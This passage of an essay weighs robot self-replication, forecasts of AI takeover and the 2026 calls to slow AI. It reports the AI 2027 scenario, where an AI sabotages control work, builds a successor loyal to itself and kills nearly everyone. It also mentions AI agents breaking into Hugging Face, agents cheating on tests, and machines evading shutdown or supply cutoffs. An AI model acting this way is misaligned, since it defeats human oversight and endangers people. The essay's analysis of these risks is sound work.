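The most direct reply came three months later in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed 15 everyday tasks as a challenge for humanoids, and Brooks had cited them as examples of what robots could not do. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot models, trained its existing model further on the tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. Its robots used a key, washed a greasy pan and made a peanut butter sandwich. They succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average.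 A model previously trained on images and text, but not on robot data, never succeeded after the same extra training.

Physical Intelligence attributes the difference to broad experience with robots. People don't write down how to scrub a pan, because they already know how and can't quite explain it, so a machine can learn very little about it from the internet. The company argues that once a model has learned enough physical skills, it needs only a little data for each new one.

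Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away when he set the challenge. His surprise is some evidence that robots are improving quickly. Rivière and Denain note that Holson had called turning a key extremely hard without force sensing, and the robot did it. But they also note that it positioned the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. For other tasks, the hardware was inadequate. Peeling an orange takes what Holson, in IEEE Spectrum, called "high-force yet high-precision fingertip actions", and the robot could peel one only with a metal tool, which the rules forbade.

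Recording demonstrations of every manual task in an industry would be feasible. If there were 10,000 different tasks and each took nine hours of demonstrations, 45 people could record them all in a year of 2,000 working hours. But robots trained on that data would succeed only about half the time, and nobody knows how much more data, or what kind, would raise the success rate to 99.999 percent.

Companies seem to have moved some way towards Brooks's view on touch. The project he criticised, described in Figure's *Project Go-Big*, used human video alone to teach a humanoid to find its way around a house, a skill for which touch hardly matters. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's next system, which has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. If the new sensors help a great deal, Brooks will have been right that touch was missing, though he may have misjudged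 how long it would take to add.

### Can robots make robots?

Robots already help make robots. They weld frames, place components on circuit boards and load the machines that shape bearings. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99 percent reliability, according to Rivière and Denain. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. A factory like this repeats a known process on parts that arrive in a known form. People still design the product, supply the materials and service the machines.

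This is much less closure than it appears, because a motor doesn't count if people still have to do any of the steps in making it. Each part also depends on earlier steps in the supply chain. Strong, compact motors usually contain magnets made from rare-earth metals, which someone must mine, separate and refine. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers.

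Humanoids may even have lowered closure for now, because people will have to set up the factories that make their components. Musk has said that nearly all of Optimus's components are new and have no supply chain yet, according to the Bulgarian news report *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (Таралеж).

Experiments in robot reproduction avoid these difficulties by starting with finished parts. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes robots built by Amira Abdel-Rahman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They look like large inchworms and consist of a few kinds of block that join magnetically. A program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to add to the structure, copy itself or build a bigger robot. Nobody has to direct the copying, but people make every block. The robots are a small working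 version of von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts, and like his machine, they do not solve the problem of closure. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, says that they cannot multiply out of control because they depend on blocks that people make.

In 2025 Lipson's group published work on robots that grow by taking parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The robots consist of motorised bars that lengthen, shorten and join by magnets. One, a tetrahedron, added a spare bar as a kind of walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Robots that take parts from one another cannot increase the total number of parts, so they cannot grow exponentially this way. But the ability could make cutting off their supplies less effective. If people stopped sending spares to a fleet of 1,000 machines, the machines might keep several hundred running for years by dismantling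 the rest.

### Industry in space

Almost none of this exists beyond Earth. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and the Japanese and American missions to asteroids have returned less than 150 grams in total. Laboratories on Earth have extracted oxygen and metal from imitation lunar soil. In the best-known case of production from local material on another world, an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. No one has yet shown that the refinery and chemical plants in Metzger and colleagues' proposed first lunar shipment would work on the Moon.

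Companies have announced much bigger plans, mostly for computing. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites to serve as data centres. Musk, who also runs SpaceX, has described factories on the Moon that would build more satellites from lunar material and launch them with an electromagnetic catapult. Google plans to test two prototype computing satellites by early 2027. Companies have launched much less so far. In November 2025, for instance, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia data-centre chip.

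A data centre in orbit would have its own power supply, so people could not stop a rogue program there by shutting down a power station on Earth. They would have to send the satellite a command or destroy it. But all its chips and solar panels would come from Earth, and no robot would be there to replace any that failed. Only the lunar factories would increase closure, and they are the least developed part of the plans.

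### From remote control to autonomy

Most working robots today would fit the first three generations of Metzger and colleagues' lunar programme, in which people make the decisions and only test the machines' autonomy. Some are starting to move between these stages. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says that its factory humanoid begins each new job under a human operator and usually learns to do it alone within a month, though the operator stays on hand for anything the robot hasn't seen before. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to take on skilled work in car production, such as welding and wiring, for at least another eight years.

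The programme's animal scale fits today's robots badly because it assumes that a robot's reasoning and manual skill improve together. A welding arm with fixed responses is at insect level. The carrot-picking robot learned from its successes and failures, which is characteristic of the mouse level, but only for one small task. Yet Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's language models, and that Musk has said the Grok model will direct Tesla's robots. Such a model can discuss in detail what people intend and how they might switch a machine off, an ability that the lunar programme leaves until its last stages. Robots may therefore be able to foresee a shutdown long before they can replace their own wrist circuits.

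## Why do forecasts of the date differ by decades or centuries?

Forecasters who seem to disagree about when robots might take over are often predicting different events, such as AI matching people at mental work, robots matching them at manual work, or a robot industry reaching full closure. Loss of control is another event, and it could come before full closure because an AI system that nobody can correct might still get people to build what it needs by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

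Forecasts also differ in form. Some forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Others give the earliest date they consider possible, or say how long a project would take once someone paid for it. Two forecasters can therefore both give 2050, even though the one giving an earliest date may expect the event in 2300.

### The long view

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon learn dexterity, gave one of the longest estimates. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such an AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. As a comparison, he noted that people had flown winged aircraft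 for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He expected each of his requirements to be much harder to meet than that landing.

Parts of this argument are out of date. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a system with broad knowledge, such as IBM's Watson, to a robot, but Figure has since done something similar with OpenAI's language models. Machines also don't need malice or hands to escape human control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no hands. His doubts about robots' dexterity have held up better.

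Brooks now gives dates, though most are earliest dates. They can be compared with a schedule by Hans Moravec, which Metzger and colleagues used to argue that robots would be ready in time for their proposed lunar industry. The dates in the right-hand column come from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), except the one for the lizard, which comes from the 2014 essay.

| Level | Moravec | Brooks |
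|---|---|---|
| Lizard | By 2020 | By 2044, with spectacular luck |
| Mouse | By 2030 | Not before 2030 |
| Monkey (Moravec) or dog (Brooks) | By 2040 | Not before 2048 |
| Human (Moravec) or a six-year-old's understanding of people (Brooks) | By 2050 | Not before 2050 |

The dates in the two columns are surprisingly close, except for the lizard, and a mouse-level machine in 2030 would fit both forecasts. But Moravec and Brooks define the levels differently. Moravec's lizard only has to recognise objects by their function, while Brooks's must have a lizard's intentions. Moravec's mouse learns from success and failure, while Brooks's has a continuing existence in which no two days are the same.

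So far, Moravec's schedule has been more accurate for manual skill than for reasoning. Some warehouse robots now roughly meet his lizard test, and the carrot-picking robot passed a small part of the mouse test. Language models already have some of the mental abilities he expected of robots only by 2040 and 2050. Metzger and colleagues expected cheap processors to be fast enough for human-level robots by 2023. If they were right, processor speed is not what keeps today's robots below human level.

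Brooks's best argument for a long wait is that deployment is slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. Almost 40 years later, the American leader, Waymo, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Technologies such as household electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

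When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. His warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument for faster change. OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualised revenue roughly three years after it released ChatGPT, so software can spread faster than his rule suggests. Machines that supplied their own labour would also remove one cause of delay in all his examples, the need to hire and train people, though they would still need mines, power lines and suppliers.

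Philip Metzger told Universe Today's *Building A Space Base, Part 3*, a 2014 interview, that a self-sufficient industry in space would take 20 to 50 years, or perhaps 10 if people really wanted it and paid for it. Counting 20 to 50 years from the interview gives 2034 to 2064. But Metzger called budget the only barrier, and nobody has yet funded the programme. If work began in 2027, the range would be 2047 to 2077. He was less worried about robot intelligence than about building robots without Earth's long supply chain. He was especially concerned about finding a motor simple enough for robots to assemble, and a large budget might not solve these problems in ten years.

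### The short view: AI 2027

The best-known forecast of an early date is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. Training leaves one of its systems, Agent-4, with drives for knowledge, successful research and power that conflict with the company's instructions. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people.

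In this scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of keeping control. They could probably still unplug the machines, but Agent-5 gives such good advice that they don't want to. The robot industry comes afterwards, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special zones where AI plans the factories and instructs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. By early 2030 the machines have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 they kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases, because people are in the way. In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

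Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary of the scenario, has most of the economy automated by about 2029. The number of robots is not absurd. A million a month would be 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025, which was about 50,000 a month. But the world already makes several million cars a month, and the scenario has governments convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War. It is much more doubtful that those robots could do the work.

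The expansion across the ocean is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own growth rate. Growth speeds up about 30 times (1.5 orders of magnitude), which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about eight months. Suppose, generously, that by the end of 2028 the robot industry already used as much energy as humanity does now. On solar power it would need about 500,000 square kilometres. By early 2030 it would be about four times as large and would cover just over half a percent of the ocean. To cover a fifth of the ocean by then, it would have to double every two months. Doubling every eight months, it would reach a fifth in 2033, only about three years later than in the scenario.

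*AI 2027*, whose lead author was Kokotajlo, concedes that "much of this is guesswork." His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland added that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but is useful because it makes people think through specific possibilities.

### How the forecasts have moved

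People can at least check a scenario that gives dates. Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had risen much less than expected. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but its valuation was behind. At 65 percent speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

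Since then the forecasts have become shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, whose earlier median was in the early 2030s, moved his by a similar amount. In August the group raised its estimate of the scenario's pace to between 70 and 90 percent. It uses the formula

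date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ speed

where 2025.25 stands for April 2025, when the scenario began, and 2027 is when its automated coder arrives. A speed of 0.75 gives mid-2027, and 0.6 gives early 2028.

The formula stretches the whole scenario by one factor, although the scenario's early and late parts are very different. The group has mostly graded predictions about computing power, test scores, revenue and help with programming. Even if AI kept up with all of these predictions, that would not show that superintelligence would follow within a year, and none of them concerns whether a robot can repair a smelter.

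The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. A person could accept every number in the update and still expect later dates, because laws, wars or accidents might slow development. Even without such interference, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it takes longer.

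Sceptics' near-term predictions can be compatible with these dates. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus expects that human-level general AI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that household robots will be "all demo and very little product." Both predictions could come true and Kokotajlo's 2028 median could still be right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives powerful AI only about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, which is also no evidence that it is decades away.

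### Task horizons and programming speed

The short view relies heavily on evidence about programming. METR, the testing group that examined the Hugging Face break-in, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. One reason for the April change was the switch to a new version of METR's test suite, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

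These horizons have grown quickly, but it is hard to derive a date from them. Nobody knows how long a horizon a system would need to replace every programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, which can change the forecast enormously. Horizons also depend on the type of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will reach horizons of years or even decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90 percent reliability. A factory without people would need reliability far above 90 percent.

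*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August forecast, therefore gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them S times as fast, the simple version of the model assumes that S − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that S is now 2, that S − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to S = 20. The remaining time is then

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

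which points to spring 2028. The answer is sensitive to both starting guesses:

| Present speed-up | S − 1 doubles every 5 months | S − 1 doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Spring 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 1.04 times | Spring 2030 | Mid-2035 |

The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought the result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, but they may overestimate it. The forecasters at AI Futures Project conceded that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 because they did not yet know of an earlier METR trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

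Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating task horizons, programming speed and company revenue gave almost the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the uncertain numbers in all three extrapolations. The group tried to make its choices before looking at the results, but admits that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced them. Its members also have disagreements that no data will quickly settle. One attributed much of the gap between Kokotajlo's date and his own to "a pure vibes-level difference".

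A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that AI can make programmers faster without making them unnecessary. If AI instantly does 95 percent of the work and people do the rest, the team is 20 times as fast, but it still produces nothing without the people. The model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually do every programming task at least as well as people. That is plausible in the long run, but a 20-fold speed-up does not show that it has happened.

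### Does AI research feed on itself?

The largest disagreement about software is over what happens after AI can do most AI research. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed, and their discoveries lead to a better AI researcher. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected about one year between automated coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. But each advance may also be harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the research gets harder.

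Small disagreements about the difficulty of research can change the forecast date by decades. Suppose superintelligence requires ten major advances and the first takes 12 months. If each later advance takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 percent more time than the one before, they take 26 years.

Computing power limits the feedback. If programmers spend half of a project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments, AI that wrote the code instantly would only double the project's speed. The August model also includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from a better method, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the arrival of an automated coder and that of AI that matches top experts at virtually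 all mental work, in case the model had missed some unavoidable delay.

Halstead also thinks it could go faster, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making computer chips. He thinks including this would make a gap of five years or more quite unlikely. But he suggests that AI systems' judgement and reliability may hold research back. If an AI researcher cheated on its experiments, as OpenAI's agents cheated on tests, people would need to check its results.

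*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to the scenario, predicts that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. It also predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by then, which is hard to defend after the Hugging Face break-in. The prediction about self-improvement is still open, and would be easier to judge if both sides agreed beforehand what "meaningfully" meant.

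### From better software to factories

Superintelligent software would bring about a robot industry sooner only if thinking could solve most of the remaining problems. It might design better hands, simulate millions of practice attempts and plan a factory in an afternoon. But some physical tests would still take a long time. A bearing that must run for 10,000 hours needs almost 14 months of continuous testing, unless engineers can learn enough from a shorter test under a heavier load.

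*AI 2027* avoids part of this delay by having people build the first factories under AI instruction. This is a strong point in its favour, because construction can start before robots have good hands. But the machines still depend on human workers, whose number limits how fast the zones can grow. Someone who thinks robots will soon replace those workers will expect a short delay, while someone who accepts the earlier illustration, in which manual work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work, will expect a delay of about 80 years.

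The definition of success can matter as much as any of this. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 different jobs done and, for each job, there is a 99 percent chance that machines can do it by 2040. They would almost certainly be able to do most of the jobs by then. If the chances were independent, however, the probability that they could do every job would be

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. The chances are not really independent, since a robot that can fit one kind of pump can probably fit another. Even so, a forecast of when machines will do nearly everything can be decades earlier than a forecast of full closure, because one missing skill can keep the whole industry dependent on people.

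### A fast timeline and a slow one

The two timelines below are illustrations, not forecasts. Both assume that world energy use stays at today's level until the last stage, when the robot industry grows from that level to the waste-heat limit.

| Stage | Fast assumptions | Slow assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top experts at mental work | Mid-2029: automated coding in mid-2028, then one year of accelerating research | 2050: research gets harder about as fast as AI improves |
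| Robots match people at manual work | Mid-2031: AI solves dexterity and reliability in two years | 2085: manual work needs a thousand times as much computing, a 35-year delay |
| Robot industry reaches full closure | Mid-2034: three years of wartime-style construction | 2135: 50 years of deployment, Brooks's minimum for reshaping an economy |
| Industry reaches the waste-heat limit | Mid-2042: eight years, as in Binder's simulation with plants running around the clock | 2195: energy use doubles every ten years, close to the pace of the fastest-growing countries |

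The final dates are about 150 years apart. Disagreement over when AI will match people at mental work, the question forecasters study most closely, accounts for only about 20 of those years. The rest comes from disagreement over robots, construction and industrial growth. The exact shares depend on the assumptions, but even a perfect forecast of AI software would leave most of the gap.

The fast column requires all four stages to go quickly. If each had a 30 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be less than 1 percent. The true figure could be much higher, because AI that arrived early and kept improving would help with every later stage. The slow column also requires all four stages to go slowly, and a breakthrough in any of them would bring the final date forward by decades.

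Loss of control has no row of its own because it could happen at almost any stage. If it happened as soon as AI matched top experts, it would come in 2029 on the fast timeline and 2050 on the slow one, a difference of only about 20 years. The machines would still need people to make and repair parts of their industry for another five years on the fast timeline and another 85 on the slow one.

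## If the danger is far off, is there reason to act now?

On the slow timeline, a robot industry would not reach full closure until 2135, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should work on the problem now. The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught AI at Stanford and was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu when he made it. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it today would not be productive.

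Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, because human-level AI would need very different methods. Translation programs, for example, had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people did. He also said he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a later version of his argument, in which he added that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." He therefore assumed that the warning would be long and that early work would achieve little. He didn't object to other people studying the danger. According to Fortune (2016), he said at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that they could start committees, as long as he didn't have to join one.

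Stuart Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison was the wrong one. People are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

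The asteroid example favors Russell's side, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and arrival date, and engineers would know roughly what they had to push. Nobody knows when a robot takeover might happen, if ever, or what kind of machine would be involved. But people could build AI more slowly, whereas they can't postpone an asteroid.

### Comparing preparation time with arrival time

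Suppose safeguards take 20 years to develop and there is a 15 percent chance that the danger arrives within 20 years. If work starts today, there is a 15 percent chance that the safeguards come too late. If work starts in ten years, they will be ready in 30 years, and the chance that they come too late is higher. Assume that the danger, if it hasn't arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in each coming year. Then the chance of being too late is

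1 − (1 − p)^((w + s)/20)

where p is the chance of arrival within 20 years, w is the number of years people wait before starting, and s is the number of years the work takes. With a ten-year wait, this gives 1 − 0.85^1.5, or about 22 percent. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Years the safeguards take | 1% chance of arrival within 20 years | 15% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
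| 5 | 0.3% now, 0.8% after waiting | 4% now, 11% after waiting | 16% now, 41% after waiting |
| 20 | 1% now, 1.5% after waiting | 15% now, 22% after waiting | 50% now, 65% after waiting |
| 40 | 2% now, 2.5% after waiting | 28% now, 33% after waiting | 75% now, 82% after waiting |

In the central example, starting now helps only if the danger arrives between 20 and 30 years from today. The chance of that is about 6.6 percent. If the danger arrives earlier, even starting now is too late, unless half-finished safeguards are useful.

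Suppose starting early costs $10 billion more than starting later, and the work has a 10 percent chance of producing effective safeguards. Starting early is then worth the money if it could prevent more than about $1.5 trillion in damage (10 billion ÷ (0.066 × 0.1)). If the chance of arrival within 20 years is only 1 percent, the figure rises to about $20 trillion, which is still a fraction of the world's annual output and far less than the damage a takeover of Earth would do.

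A low probability is therefore not enough to support Ng's conclusion. His other assumption, that early work has no chance of helping, matters more, because if it is true, the work isn't worth paying for however great the danger. Ng could reply that the same arithmetic would justify spending on almost any catastrophe someone can imagine. That objection is fair, so the 10 percent figure needs evidence.

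### The case for waiting

Early work may focus on the wrong kind of machine. The control scheme that von Tiesenhausen drew up for NASA's lunar factory assumed that engineers would write the programs at every level, but developers now train their most capable systems instead. The NASA team also asked which abilities a machine needs to defeat its own off switch, and that question remains much more relevant. This suggests that early work is more likely to stay useful if it addresses general problems rather than particular designs.

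Dario Amodei now wants AI development to slow down, but he thinks waiting was right until recently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. By his reasoning, it may still be too early for much of the safety work on robot industry, because nobody can test a safeguard on a machine that copies itself from raw materials until such a machine exists.

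Waiting could also make the work quicker, but starting now need not delay it. If ten years of progress cut the preparation time from 20 years to eight, people who started in ten years would finish in year 18, two years before the planned end of a project that began today. The people on the earlier project could switch to the better method in year ten and finish no later, unless they had become too attached to their first approach to abandon it. If they switched, they would have wasted money on that first approach.

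### Hard-to-reverse choices and late signs

Some safeguards are easy to include at the design stage and very hard to add later. A company planning a lunar industry could make every machine depend on a "vitamin", a bulky item that has to be supplied from Earth. If the company left this out and the industry grew to 40,000 tonnes, adding the safeguard would mean rebuilding all the machines, which might no longer obey an order to be rebuilt.

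Clear signs of danger could also come too late. Suppose people want safeguards ready before a robot industry uses as much energy as humanity does now. If the industry doubles every year and the safeguards take 20 years, work has to begin 20 doublings earlier, when the industry uses about a millionth as much energy as humanity, or 20 megawatts. A single aluminium smelter can use more than ten times that. If the safeguards take five years, work can wait until the industry reaches 3 percent of human energy use. If the industry doubles only every 20 years, work on safeguards that take 20 years can wait until it reaches half. Expecting slow growth is therefore a much better reason to wait than expecting the industry to start late.

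Governments also take time to react. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, about the length of one American presidential term, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Does distant danger crowd out present harms?

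Critics often say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Ng thought lost jobs were the bigger worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, a source of present harms or a benefit, and then rated their concerns.

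Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. This is good evidence about what the public worries about soon after reading a headline. It is much weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. If a funder pays a researcher to spend a year on lunar replicators, that time is not available for work on biased hiring software.

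Warnings of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want early action on a distant danger may get further by talking about nearer harms.

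### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently the argument was mostly about whether to study the danger. In 2026 it shifted to whether to slow AI down, and many of the people asking for a slowdown worked at the companies building AI. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow it.

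The letter applied Russell's argument to slowing down, since rules and ways of checking that rivals obey them also take time to develop. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces figures according to which the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Those shares are small, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers.

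They wanted government help because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, even if each would prefer that everyone slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thought the letter too mild. In comments quoted by thezvi, he wrote that the fear behind its phrase "emerging risks" was of automated factories whose robots build more factories, and of self-replicating data centres that double every three hours until they cover the continents. This is one of the few mentions of robot industry in the debate. Doubling every three hours is about 2,900 times as fast as Binder's one doubling a year, and faster than duckweed grows.

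In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the Hugging Face break-in. He wanted independent evaluators working inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

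Whether he is right depends on how near the danger is. In the earlier example, with 20 years of preparation and a 15 percent chance that the danger arrives in that time, a two-year delay lowers the chance of being too late only slightly, from 15 to about 14 percent. But if preparation takes five years and the danger has a 50 percent chance of arriving in that time, the same delay lowers the chance from 50 to 34 percent. A short slowdown is therefore worth much more to people who expect superintelligence by 2030 than to people who expect it in 2050.

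On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The pace of development would depend on progress in safeguards, and companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic plans to try 14. If a company produced a new generation every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50 to 75 percent. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

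On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

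### Who rejected a slowdown

The technology writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China responded by calling it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. This may make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept, but it gives Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

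Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies might instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a company's own tests.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. Both are real risks, but leaving the decision to the companies is risky too, since OpenAI did not notice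 its agents' break-in until six days after it ended.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that audits would stop a company determined to game them. He says the evaluators already inside the companies have less access than the companies promised, and he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely.

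The politics may soon change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation. But the White House may respond coolly, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

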